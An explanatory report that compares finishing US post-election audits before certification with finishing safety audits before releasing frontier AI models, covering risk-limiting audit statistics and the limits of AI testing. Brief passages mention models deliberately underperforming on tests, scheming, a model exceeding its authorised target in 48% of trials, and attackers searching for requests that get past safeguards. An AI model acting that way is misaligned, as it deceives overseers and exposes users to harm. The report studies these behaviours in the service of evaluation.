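# Finishing safety audits before an AI model is released, compared with finishing election audits before certification

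## How an election result becomes final and how an AI model is released

In the United States, officials check the vote count in several ways before certification, the official act that declares the result final and entitles the winner to the office. One check is the post-election audit, in which officials compare reported vote totals with paper ballots, regardless of the margin. Election experts hold that an audit that can change the outcome must finish before certification.

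The companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, also check them before releasing them to the public. A safety audit is a structured check of a model, its safeguards or its developer's safety claims, meant to inform decisions such as whether to release the model. Should release wait until safety audits are finished, as election experts want certification to wait until election audits are finished? None of the works cited here makes this comparison.

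### From the count to the oath of office

When the polls close, local officials start publishing totals. These totals stay unofficial even when a results page shows "100% Precincts Reporting", according to *Election Results, Canvass, and Certification* (2026), a guide from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that advises states on running elections. A television network that "calls" a race is making a projection.

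The canvass, or official tally, comes next. Officials reconcile the number of ballots with the number of voters and make sure that the totals include every valid ballot, whether cast early, by mail, from overseas or on election day. This includes valid provisional ballots, which people cast when officials still have to confirm their eligibility. In Kansas, the elected county commissioners do this work in public. They rule on the provisional ballots and then certify the county's results, according to the Kansas Secretary of State's *Step By Step Election Cycle*.

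Most states require a post-election audit around this point. In a traditional audit, officials pick a fixed share of precincts, machines or ballots, usually count the paper by hand, and compare the result with the machine totals. According to the MIT Election Lab's *What are post-election audits?*, thirty-six states required traditional audits as of August 2026, and seven required risk-limiting audits, which sample ballots until there is strong enough evidence that the reported outcome is correct, or else count them all by hand. Nebraska has no audit statute, but its secretary of state works with counties to run an audit after every statewide election. The draft of the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary National Standards for Election Audits* (2026) gives a dozen examples of audits, including reviews of ballot design and of access for voters with disabilities, but this comparison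 concerns only audits that check the count.

Officials then certify the results, attesting in writing that they are a true and accurate account of all the votes cast. This usually happens twice, first locally and then at the state level, where an official or board compiles the local results and signs a certificate of election. Local deadlines range from one day after the election in New Hampshire to 30 days in West Virginia, and most fall within two weeks, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *What is Election Certification?* (2022). The signatory also varies by state and may be a town clerk, a canvassing board or, in Delaware's counties, a court.

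Coles, Halvorson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Coordinating Audits and Recounts to Strengthen Election Verification* that states use "certification" for an initial local step, a later statewide one, and sometimes a last one after all recounts and lawsuits are over. Here it means the act that entitles the winner to the office, which is normally the state certification in a state or federal race.

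A close result may lead to a recount, in which officials count all the ballots in a race again. Some states order recounts automatically (Alabama does so when the losing margin is no more than half a percent), and many let a losing candidate ask for one. Recounts can come before or after certification, depending on the state. Florida's machine recounts must finish by the ninth day after the election, before state certification on the fourteenth, while a Georgia candidate can ask for a recount only after the results are certified. *State Election Canvassing Timeframes and Recount Thresholds* (2022), a summary from the National Association of Secretaries of State, lists both rules. Michigan also takes recount requests after certification. Jackson (2026), in *Michigan certifies November election results after record-breaking turnout*, reported on Monday, November 23 that candidates had until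 5 p.m. that Wednesday to request a recount.

Certification does not rule out an election contest, which is a lawsuit or legislative proceeding that challenges a declared result. The deadlines are short, such as two days after the state canvass in Iowa and twenty days after the election in Pennsylvania. According to *State and Federal Election Contests* (2024), a survey by the National Task Force on Election Crises (NTFEC), the challenger has the burden of proof and must generally show that the disputed votes outnumber the margin of victory. A court can then confirm the winner, declare a different one or, very rarely, void the election.

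The US House of Representatives is the final judge of elections to its own seats. Under the main federal procedure, a losing candidate has 30 days from the state's declaration of the result to file a contest, and the House may provisionally seat the certified winner in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Contested Election Act*. The House seated Loretta Sanchez of California, the certified winner of a 1996 race, while it considered her opponent's contest, which it dismissed in February 1998. A contest can therefore continue after the oath of office, the final step in the sequence, although all results must be certified before the newly elected officials are sworn in.

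Kansas went through most of these steps in the four weeks after November 3, 2026. According to the Kansas Secretary of State's *Post-Election Audit*, counties hand-count one percent of precincts for each race selected for audit, and for the August primary they had to finish before the county canvass. They also run extra audits in close races. The state board certified the November results on December 1. Carpenter (2026) reported in *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals* that auditing had shifted fewer than 100 votes across three statewide races, the closest of which was decided by 5,600 votes. A Senate recount that cost $47,500 added two votes to one candidate's total.

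### Audits and recounts

Election audits and recounts both involve checking ballots again, and newspapers often confuse them. An audit is routine and happens regardless of the reported result, while a recount responds to something about a particular race, usually a narrow margin. According to a 2024 explainer by Verified Voting, a nonprofit that works on election technology, an audit can give confidence in the outcome from a fraction of the ballots, whereas a recount usually covers all of them. Verified Voting also notes that in good audits people examine the ballots themselves, whereas most recounts use scanners again.

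Recounts and audits also differ in legal effect. Almost all recounts are binding, but Coles and colleagues found that only about half the states that conduct audits make the audit's result official. Their example is Georgia in 2020. The state audited the presidential race by counting every ballot by hand, which confirmed Joe Biden's narrow win, but under Georgia's audit law the hand count could not change the official totals. Because the certified margin was below half a percent, Donald Trump could request a recount, and counties ran all the ballots through scanners again and then certified the results a second time.

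An audit can also become what is effectively a recount. In a risk-limiting audit, if a sample of ballots doesn't support the reported winner, officials sample more and, if necessary, count every ballot by hand.

### From training to public access

The steps before an AI release have less settled names, and companies do not all take them in the same order. The first is training, in which a developer uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's numerical parameters (weights) until the model performs well. Further training then shapes how the model responds to requests. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at different stages, called checkpoints. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as "frontier" if its general capabilities are no more than a year behind the best in existence.

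A company's staff often use a model before anyone outside can, which is called internal deployment. Brundage and colleagues treat a system as deployed once a company makes it available for direct, economically relevant use by people inside or outside the firm. A model can therefore be deployed for months without being released, and some models are never released. "Release" here always means access for outsiders.

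Internal testing may overlap with all of this. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, describes a two-stage procedure that many developers follow. First the developer tests whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as whether it could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

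Some developers also have outsiders test their models at this stage. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The outside tests of GPT-5 included offensive hacking, planning laboratory experiments, and working alone on long tasks. Groups working on cybersecurity and biology tested versions with and without safeguards, since a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test.

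The developer then decides whether to release the model. It usually publishes a system card, its own report on how it tested the model and what it found, often with summaries of the outside evaluations. It may release the model to everyone at once or in stages, starting with a small or vetted group and widening access as evidence accumulates.

Developers keep changing a model after its release. They patch it by changing the model itself, its instructions or the filters around it. They also connect it to new tools and products, so the system people use a few months later may differ in important ways from the one testers examined.

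How much of this a developer can do depends on the form of release. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its partners control. Users send it requests over the internet, and the developer can change or end their access. Anyone can download, copy and run the parameters of an open-weight model on hardware the developer doesn't control. They can also retrain the model, so testing before release has to account for this. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained them further for dangerous uses to estimate what a malicious user could achieve in biology or hacking.

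### The external evaluators

An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the evidence about it. Four organisations come up repeatedly. METR, a nonprofit, is best known for measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, and has published a report on OpenAI's o1 model. The other two are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. Their testing before release has found safety problems that developers then dealt with before the public got access, as Brundage and colleagues note.

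These bodies do not have the standing of a canvassing board. OpenAI requires its outside assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements and reviews what they want to publish for confidentiality and accuracy. It also offers to pay them, though some decline, and payment does not depend on their findings.

### Testing a model and auditing a claim

An evaluator can test a model by giving a checkpoint a set of hacking problems and recording how many it solves. If the developer has already run such problems and concluded that the model is not much help to criminals, an evaluator can instead audit that claim by checking whether the developer's methods and data support it. The audit might not involve using the model at all.

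The gpt-oss review was of this second kind. OpenAI judged that few outsiders had the equipment to repeat its retraining experiments, so over several weeks it shared its methods and results with external reviewers and asked for recommendations. It changed the final experiments to reflect the recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. The Frontier Model Forum calls such work "confirmation" and distinguishes it from "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders use their own methods.

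Brundage and colleagues define the terms a little differently. They use "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a model or a company, and "verification" for establishing whether a specific claim is true. An assessment may involve either or both. They reserve "frontier AI audit" for rigorous third-party work based on deep access to non-public information, and few existing checks would qualify. This report uses "safety audit" more broadly, to cover both tests of models and reviews of claims, provided that they are structured and inform a decision.

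Elections have a similar pair of checks. Before voting begins, officials test the equipment by running a deck of test ballots through the machines to see whether they count correctly. The post-election audit checks a claim, the totals that officials have reported from real ballots.

### The question

*Best Practices*, a set of guidelines for post-election audits, says the audit must finish before officials certify the results, the step that makes them final. The audit must either verify the outcome or correct it through a full recount, so it can change the winner.

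A release gate is a rule that a model may not be released until a stated condition is met. Anyone who proposes one modelled on election audits has to say which check must finish before which step, and why that step rather than an earlier or later one. For AI, both the check and the step are still undecided. The check could be the developer's own tests, an external evaluator's tests, or an audit of the developer's safety claims. The step could be deploying the model internally for the first time, first giving a vetted group access, opening a hosted model to the public, or posting the weights for download.

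## The election rule that audits must finish before results are final

The 2008 rule in *Best Practices* requires officials to complete a post-election audit before "finalizing official election results". The audit must either verify the outcome or correct it "through a 100% recount", a count of every ballot in the race.

### Timing and binding force

The rule requires the audit to finish before results are final and to be binding, meaning that its findings can change the official result.

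Suppose a county reports that candidate A beat candidate B by 400 votes, and auditors then discover that a scanner misread enough ballots to put the result in doubt. If the audit finishes on time but has no legal effect, officials must still certify A despite the evidence. If the law orders a full hand count but the auditors finish a week after certification, the count may show that B won, but A already holds the certificate of election. B then has to go to court, if the deadline for an election contest hasn't passed.

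An audit that meets only one of the demands can still expose a faulty scanner before the next election or give a losing candidate grounds to ask for a recount. But it can't ensure that the right person takes office, because that depends on someone else acting on the auditors' findings.

*Best Practices* also requires states to fit their audits to their recount laws. Officials who have hand-counted a batch of ballots for an audit should not normally have to count it again for a recount of the same race, although unexplained discrepancies may call for a second count. Georgia's audit and recount rules fit poorly in 2020, so the state counted all its presidential ballots by hand for the audit and again by scanner for the recount.

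### The draft federal standards

In February 2026 the U.S. Election Assistance Commission proposed voluntary national standards for all kinds of election audits, including many unrelated to the vote count. Because these audits serve different purposes, the draft sets no single deadline. Audits should "be completed in time for the results to be useful". An audit meant to confirm or correct an outcome should be finished before certification. A review of poll worker materials can finish later, as long as trainers have the results before the next round of training.

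The draft is softer than the 2008 rule. *Best Practices* uses "must", while the draft says only that an official "may determine" that an outcome audit should finish before certification. The draft's timing standard is also vague about whether an audit's findings are binding. It asks officials to plan how they will use the results, and its sample wording mentions procedures for investigating and resolving discrepancies, but it does not require a full recount when an audit casts doubt on the winner. A state could probably meet the standard with an audit that finishes on time but has no effect on the election result. The draft acknowledges that officials may have little control over which races they audit, because state law often dictates how they choose them. They can end up checking an uncontested race or a landslide while a close race goes unexamined.

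Mark Lindeman, the executive editor of the 2008 guidelines and of a 2018 edition, still welcomed the draft. In Verified Voting's *Election Audit Standards Public Comment* (2026), he agreed that an audit's timeliness depends on its goals. He also suggested that the commission explain early in the document that audits may lead to immediate corrections, inform later improvements, or do both. His view of timeliness is consistent with the older guidelines, which concern only audits of the count. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, takes the draft to mean that an audit of the count must leave enough time to deal with any discrepancies before certification. Its *Audit law strengthens Alabama elections* (2026) applies that reading to a new state law.

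The commission does not appear to have adopted a final version. The draft has "X date" where the adoption date should go. Public comments closed on April 27, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Request for Comment* (2026). One of the four commissioners resigned three days later, and on July 9 the White House dismissed two of the others and let the last one resign. The agency needs three votes to act, and earlier periods without a quorum delayed updates to the federal guidelines for voting machines (Congressional Research Service, *Commission Without Commissioners*, 2026). According to an August notice from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2026), staff can keep preparing policy for future commissioners, but nobody can adopt it. On October 9, Stella (2026) reported in *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* that the commission still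 could not make new policy.

Even a final version would not bind the states, because Congress let the commission set requirements for them on only two matters, both about voter registration.

### How far the states follow the rule

According to the MIT Election Lab, fewer than 25 states required post-election audits in 2008, when the rule appeared. By 2020, 44 did. Most current requirements are for traditional audits. Mississippi is the only state to require a procedural audit, in which officials check whether people followed the rules, for instance by signing the proper forms and sealing the ballots. Ohio, Oregon and Washington let officials run a risk-limiting audit instead of a traditional one.

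These figures show how much auditing has spread, but not how many states follow the 2008 rule, which depends on when each state audits and what the law lets the audit change. Five states illustrate how much both vary.

| State | When the audit happens | Can it change the official result? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | Before certification | Yes |
| Georgia | Before certification | Unclear |
| Michigan | Within 30 days after the canvass | No |
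| Florida | After the county certifies | Not by itself |
| Alabama | 31 days after the election, or once the time for contests runs out if that is sooner | No |

Hawaii comes closest to the rule. Its chief election officer may use electronic totals instead of a hand count only if officials audit a random sample of precincts before certification. The sample must include at least 10 percent of the precincts that use the electronic system, according to Verified Voting's *Audit Law Database*. If the paper and the machines disagree, the officer must immediately expand the audit to determine the extent of the misreporting, according to FindLaw's *Hawaii Revised Statutes Division 1. Government § 16-42*. The audit's results are binding, according to Verified Voting's *Hawaii Audit Laws*. Hawaii still leaves more to discretion than the 2008 rule, because administrative rules govern how far the expanded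 audit goes.

The Hawaii State Legislature also barred anyone from upgrading, patching or otherwise altering the voting system until 30 days after the election, so the auditors check the same system that counted the votes. AI developers, by contrast, often keep changing a model after evaluators have tested it.

In a special session this year, Georgia's legislature extended risk-limiting audits to more races, including those for the US House, governor and attorney general, and counties must finish them before final certification. The law also caps the risk limit, which is the maximum chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome, at six percent in 2026 and five percent from 2028. But Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws* notes that the statute doesn't specify whether the audit results are binding, and the 2020 precedent suggests that they may not be. This is a particular problem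 for risk-limiting audits because the risk limit is defined in terms of correcting wrong outcomes. If a full hand count can't replace the reported totals, the audit may find the right winner but leave the wrong one in place until another procedure corrects the result.

In Michigan the 30-day window can close before or after certification. The timing matters little because, as Verified Voting notes, the audit doesn't affect the certified result and the law provides no way for it to lead to a recount. Officials use the findings mainly for training. In *2024 postelection recount and audit report confirms Michigan's elections are secure* (2025), published in October 2025, eleven months after the election, the State of Michigan promised better training to help clerks avoid common minor errors. That would have been far too late to correct a result, but it was in time for training before the 2026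 elections, so the audit was on time by the logic of the draft federal standards.

Florida's counties start auditing immediately after they certify and have seven days to finish, under the current statute in Florida Senate's *Voting system audit* (2026). A manual audit covers one randomly chosen race in one to two percent of a county's precincts, while an automated audit covers every race in at least 20 percent of precincts. By December 15 the county must report any discrepancies, their likely cause, and how to avoid them in future elections. The state certifies fourteen days after an election, but in 2024 the audits could run until November 25, twenty days after the election, according to Informing Democracy's *Audits*.

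A Florida audit has nevertheless provided evidence that helped to change results, though the change itself required a court. According to Verified Voting's *Audit Laws*, a 2012 audit in Palm Beach County found discrepancies, and a court-sanctioned hand recount then changed the outcomes of two village elections.

Alabama's new law makes even that unlikely. From this year's general election, each county must audit at least one precinct in one race and count at least 30 ballots by hand. Because the audit starts outside the period for contesting the result, R Street calls its findings "informational (but not actionable)" and recommends holding the audit before certification. The current timing is fine for the aim Governor Kay Ivey describes, which is to evaluate equipment and procedures rather than change results.

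Alabama's law shows a weakness in basing an audit's deadline on its purpose. A state can avoid the earlier deadline by giving its audit a more modest goal. An AI developer could likewise describe its safety audits as research for the next model, and then none of them would have to finish before the current model is released. The draft's approach works only if someone first decides that at least one audit must be able to change the outcome.

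Other states follow parts of the rule. Illinois audits five percent of precincts before certification, but mostly by running the ballots through machines again. Indiana's audits happen only in certain circumstances and never lead to a full recount. Louisiana has had an audit law since 2022 but can't carry it out until it buys voting equipment that leaves a paper record for voters to check.

### Why officials may not withhold certification

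Even when audits must come before certification, state law generally makes certification a mandatory duty and gives officials no discretion to reject results because they suspect that something went wrong.

Michigan's county boards of canvassers had to meet by 9 a.m. on November 5, 2026, two days after the election, and "proceed without delay", according to Protect Democracy's *Michigan Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026). Protect Democracy's *MI Certification Toolkit* (2024) says that a board member who refuses to certify has probably broken state election law and may face criminal charges, and that voters may also be able to sue.

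A court can also compel officials to certify, usually through a writ of mandamus, which orders them to perform a legal duty. In June 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary because they distrusted the voting machines. The secretary of state asked the state supreme court to intervene, and it ordered them to certify. They did so within days, by a vote of two to one. Later that year the supervisors of Cochise County, Arizona, let their deadline pass without certifying, and a judge ordered them to certify by the end of the day. In October 2024 Robert McBurney, a judge in Georgia, ruled that county election officials must certify even when they suspect fraud or error. Officials can report their suspicions to prosecutors, and candidates can raise them by contesting the election in court.

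There is a good reason for this, though it may look like putting speed ahead of accuracy. Many canvassers are elected politicians or party appointees, and a board is poorly equipped to judge a disputed claim of fraud. If suspicion were enough to refuse certification, a few members could block a result they disliked by voting no. Audits, recounts and contests are better ways to handle doubts. Audit rules are set before anyone knows whom the findings will help, a recount produces new figures, and in a contest the challenger has to prove the case.

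The 2008 rule is best understood as advice to the people who write election laws. It gives a canvassing board no power to delay certification. If an audit is unfinished at the deadline, officials will usually have to certify anyway, unless the law grants them more time. A state that wants its audits to finish before certification has to start them early, pay for enough staff, and set the certification date late enough to allow a full hand count.

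It can't push that date back very far, either. A new Congress takes office on January 3. In a presidential year, each state has to certify its electors at least six days before they vote in December, and the president's term begins on January 20. Somebody has to hold these offices when the old terms end, whatever the audits find.

Nothing forces an AI company to release a model by a particular day. Even under heavy commercial pressure, it can hold back a model it has doubts about, whereas a canvassing board may not hold back a result for that reason. A release gate could therefore be stricter than the election rule and delay release until the audit is finished, however long that takes. But nothing would then force the audit to end. Election law protects winners from endless checks, and anyone designing a release gate would have to decide whether developers should get similar protection.

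### Whether certification is the right deadline

Certification is often not final, because recounts and contests can follow it. Georgia, for example, certified its 2020 presidential result twice. If officials can redo a certification, an audit that finishes a week later might still seem to be in time. Removing a winner who has taken office is much harder than redoing a certification. Kansas certified this year's results on December 1, more than a month before the new Congress meets, and auditors could count many ballots in that time.

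This objection is right that certification can be reversed. The 2008 rule also refers to "finalizing" results, and some states certify two or three times before a result is final, so a state that audited after the local certification but before the last one would arguably comply.

Certification changes who has to act on a mistake. Before it, election officials can correct a mistake found by a binding audit as part of their ordinary work, even if no candidate complains. Afterwards, the loser usually has to request a recount or file an election contest, and the deadlines are tight. For example, an audit on Florida's 2024 timetable could have finished on the last day that Pennsylvania allows for filing a contest.

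Recounts are also a poor substitute for audits when the error is large, because many states offer or order recounts only in close races. A programming mistake that gave one candidate's votes to another might produce a lead of five or ten points. The loser in such a state would have no right to a recount, and without an audit might have no evidence to bring to court. An audit can catch this kind of error, but if it comes after certification, the loser still has to persuade a court to act on the findings.

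Certification is the right deadline only because of how states have written their laws. A legislature could let officials reopen a certified result because of an audit at any time before the oath of office, and audits could then safely finish after certification. They would still have to finish early enough for officials to count every ballot by hand before the oath, because a serious problem found the day before would leave no time to find out who won.

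## When an audit counts as finished

An audit deadline is only as clear as the meaning of "finished", and people use the word in three ways. They may mean that the auditors have carried out every planned step, answered their question to a standard they set beforehand, or run out of time.

Suppose a county hand-counts two precincts as planned and discovers that a scanner misread a tenth of the ballots in one of them. The auditors have completed their steps, but they don't know who won. Or suppose they keep drawing ballots until the certification deadline, when the audit ends even if the evidence is weak.

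Traditional election audits mainly count as finished when officials have completed the required steps. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009) reviewed the state laws of the time in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* and found that the most common rule was to count a fixed share of precincts or machines and stop. They objected that such laws focus on the size of the first sample and neglect the more important question of how to decide whether to stop or keep counting. Officials can complete every step of such an audit without limiting the chance that they certify the wrong candidate.

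In an election audit, officials need to know whether the errors are big enough to have changed the winner. Asking whether the audit would find an error doesn't help much, because some voters make faint or stray marks, and people and scanners disagree about a few ballots in almost any large sample.

### The risk-limiting audit

A risk-limiting audit finishes when it has determined whether the reported winner really won. In *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) define such an audit as one that not only meets the risk limit but also never changes a correct reported outcome. "Outcome" here means who won, not the exact vote totals, which Stark (2022), in *ALPHA*, considers practically impossible to get right.

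The risk limit is the largest chance that an audit will fail to correct the result when the reported winner actually lost. Lindeman and Stark (2012) warn in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* that people sometimes misread it as the chance that the final result is wrong. If most reported winners did win, far fewer than 5 percent of audited results will be wrong under a 5 percent limit.

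In an odd example from Bernhard and colleagues, officials count every ballot by hand with a probability of 95 percent and otherwise do nothing. This meets their definition of a risk-limiting audit with a 5 percent limit. The guarantee comes entirely from the hand count, and a better audit is designed to avoid that count when the reported winner really won.

### How BRAVO works

BRAVO is the simplest and most widely tried way to do this, according to Stark, who developed it with two colleagues. Officials draw ballots at random, and people read them. The auditors need to know the reported result, but not how the machines read any particular ballot.

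Take a race between two candidates with a reported result of 55 percent to 45 percent and a risk limit of 5 percent. The auditors keep a running number, which starts at 1. They draw a ballot at random from all the ballots in the race, read it, and return it to the pile, so the same ballot may come up twice. If it shows a vote for the reported winner, they multiply the running number by 1.10. If it shows a vote for the loser, they multiply by 0.90. They stop when the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 0.05. After w ballots for the winner and l for the loser, the running number is

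T = 1.10^w × 0.90^l

Each multiplier is the probability of drawing that ballot if the report is right, divided by the probability if the race was a tie. For a vote for the winner, that is 0.55 divided by 0.50, or 1.10. For a vote for the loser, it is 0.45 divided by 0.50, or 0.90.

The number grows slowly. Even if every ballot showed a vote for the winner, the auditors would need to check 32 ballots before they could stop. If the first 100 ballots split 55 to 45, matching the reported result, the number is only about 1.65. If the split is 330 to 270 after 600 ballots, the number is about 20.2, and the auditors can stop.

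Stopping when the running number reaches 20 limits the chance of confirming a wrong outcome to at most 5 percent. The number behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1. If the race was really a tie, each ballot is as likely to multiply the money by 1.10 as by 0.90, so on average it stays the same. The gambler then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because otherwise a plan to quit at $20 would make a profit on average. If the reported winner actually lost, the gambler's odds are worse. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939, and BRAVO applies a test that Abraham Wald published in 1945.

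The word "ever" means that auditors can look at the evidence as often as they like. With many ordinary statistical tests, someone who checks after every observation and stops at the first good result will be wrong more often than the test's stated error rate. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) shows that a closely related audit keeps its risk limit over any number of rounds of sampling.

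In a race with more than two candidates, the auditors keep a separate running number for the winner against each loser, and every number has to reach the stopping value before the audit can finish. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) gives the example of a race in which three candidates received 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 votes. At a 5 percent risk limit, the auditors would need to check at least 14 ballots, and 123 on average if the reported counts were accurate.

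### How many ballots it takes

Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, give a formula for the number of ballots that auditors should expect to draw when the reported shares are correct. For a two-candidate race with risk limit α and a reported winner's share s, it becomes

expected sample ≈ [ln(1/α) + 0.5 × ln(2s)] ÷ [s × ln(2s) + (1 − s) × ln(2 − 2s)]

At a 5 percent risk limit, the sample is about 153 ballots for a reported result of 60–40, 608 for 55–45, and 15,000 for 51–49. The sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a margin one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many ballots.

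The number of people who voted has little effect on how many ballots auditors need to read. California cast 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, and Lindeman and Stark calculated that auditors could have confirmed Barack Obama's reported 61 percent at a 10 percent risk limit by reading roughly 97 of them. Close races, which need larger samples, are also less common than they may seem. In *BRAVO* (2012), Lindeman, Stark and Yates looked at 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008 and found a median expected sample of 307 ballots.

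Auditors can check even fewer ballots if the voting machine records how it read each one. In a comparison audit, officials compare each sampled ballot with that record. With a 10-point margin and a 10 percent risk limit, Lindeman and Stark's rule lets auditors stop after 48 ballots if they find no errors, while the ballot-reading method would need about 480. When Lindeman and Stark wrote, however, many voting systems couldn't produce such records.

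### The full hand count

The auditors keep drawing ballots until the running number reaches 20, but they can stop sampling at any point and count every ballot by hand. Lindeman and Stark's version of the method requires a full count if the number falls to 0.011.

In *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program*, a 2018 paper on Colorado's first statewide audits, Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues say the full count should then become the official result.

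Hand counters also make mistakes. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (Rivest, 2018) therefore defines the correct outcome as the result of a full manual count, "imperfect as it is". Most states' laws do much the same. This definition gives an audit a clear end point, because the number of ballots is finite and counting all of them settles the outcome.

BRAVO sometimes leads to a full count even though the right person won. Suppose the machines reported 55–45 but the true result was 52–48. The running number will then tend to shrink, because the sample contains more votes for the loser than the reported result predicts. *ClipAudit* (2017), a paper on a rival method, describes a race with 50,000 ballots in which the winner's true share is 60 percent but the reported share is 70 percent. BRAVO would very probably require counting all 50,000. Stark designed the ALPHA method partly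 to avoid this. It adjusts its estimate of the winner's share using the ballots already drawn, and in some of Stark's examples it needs samples smaller by a factor of about 100,000. In all these cases the error leads to extra counting, but the right candidate still wins.

A deadline can interrupt a risk-limiting audit, but officials would still know how far they had got. If time ran out with the running number at 8, the evidence would satisfy a risk limit of 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent, but not the 5 percent limit, so the audit would be unfinished by its own standard.

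### Checking the paper first

If someone has removed or added a box of ballots, auditors can sample perfectly and still confirm the wrong winner. Before the audit, officials therefore need to check that the paper trail is complete and unaltered, which election experts call a compliance audit. They compare the number of ballots in storage with the number in the results, and examine pollbooks, seals and custody records. Lindeman and Stark warn that a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence on these points.

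This condition is hard to meet. Bernhard and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no state had adequate laws to protect its paper trail and produce evidence that it had done so. The 5 percent risk limit applies only to what the surviving paper shows.

### What a safety audit lacks

Election officials can list every ballot, so auditors can give each one the same chance of selection. Lindeman and Stark give the example of an inventory that records 71,026 ballots in 350 numbered batches. But nobody can list everything that people will ask a model to do. A request of only twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10^80 possible wordings, and users also attach files, connect tools and hold long conversations.

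Evaluators can't draw a random sample from what users will do after release. They have to write or collect their own test cases, which reflect what they happened to think of. The number of possible cases is a smaller problem, because BRAVO's sample size barely depends on the number of ballots, and the method would work on an endless supply of them.

Evaluators have no agreed way to judge many of the answers an AI model gives. Election officials settle the rules for reading ambiguous marks before the audit starts, and most ballots are easy to read anyway. But when evaluators test whether a model gives substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, two biologists may disagree about whether the same answer does so. The right judgment may also depend on how much the person asking already knows.

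The biggest gap is that safety audits have nothing like a full hand count. If test results are ambiguous, evaluators can run more tests, but no last test settles the matter by definition. The hand count also protects rightful winners from false alarms, because auditors can't overturn a result based on a sample alone. Evaluators may pass a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one, and they have no full count that would reveal either mistake.

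Running out of time is a bigger problem for a safety audit than for an election audit. An interrupted election audit still leaves a measure of the risk so far, which anyone can compare with the risk limit. If evaluators lose access to a model halfway through their work, they have only a list of which tests they ran and which they didn't.

### What clean trials can show

Evaluators can still get a precise answer to a narrower question, such as how often a model fails on a certain kind of request. If the model fails on a fraction p of these requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n independently drawn requests is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so evaluators who see no failures can put a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

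After 300 clean trials, a failure rate of 1 percent is still plausible. Evaluators need about 30,000 clean trials to lower the upper bound to 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 trials in all if they see a single failure. Even that rate may be too high, because a model that failed once in 10,000 requests and received a million such requests a day would fail about 100 times a day.

A reported failure rate of zero means little without the number of trials. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 percent. A hundred trials without a failure would be consistent with a true rate as high as 3 percent, while 10,000 would lower that limit to 0.03 percent. Six days after publishing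 the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

The rule of three also requires the trials to be independent. If evaluators reword each of ten requests 3,000 times, they have 30,000 tests but far less evidence than 30,000 independent tests would provide, because the model's answers to rewordings of the same request are likely to succeed or fail together.

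Attackers cause a more serious problem, because they search for failures. If one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards, evaluators who test 30,000 random requests have about a 97 percent chance of seeing no failures. An attacker can write a program that tries variations until one works, then reuse that request and share it, so the failure rate for anyone who has it is close to 100 percent. The evaluators' bound of 1 in 10,000 may still be correct for the kind of requests they sampled, but it doesn't measure the risk from attackers.

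An election audit's risk limit holds against deliberate fraud as well as honest mistakes because the fraud happens before the auditors draw their sample. Hall and colleagues insist that officials report the totals before anyone selects the ballots to check, so the person behind the fraud couldn't have known which ballots the auditors would draw. With a released model, the attacker acts after the evaluators have taken their sample.

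Developers partly make up for this through red teaming, in which specialists attack a model before release. If ten skilled people fail to break a safeguard in a month, an attacker with similar skills and less time will probably fail too. But nobody can convert this result into a failure rate, and it offers little reassurance about attackers who are more skilled or more patient.

### Saturated tests

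Evaluators can also complete a test that is no longer informative. Developers often use relatively easy tasks to rule out a dangerous ability, reasoning that a model that fails them can't do the real task. But a model that passes may or may not be able to do the harder one. Once models score near the maximum, the test is saturated and can no longer distinguish worrying models from very worrying ones.

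Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, assesses whether the model had crossed one of the company's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had set scores in advance below which it could easily rule this out. Opus 4.6 roughly reached them, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees.

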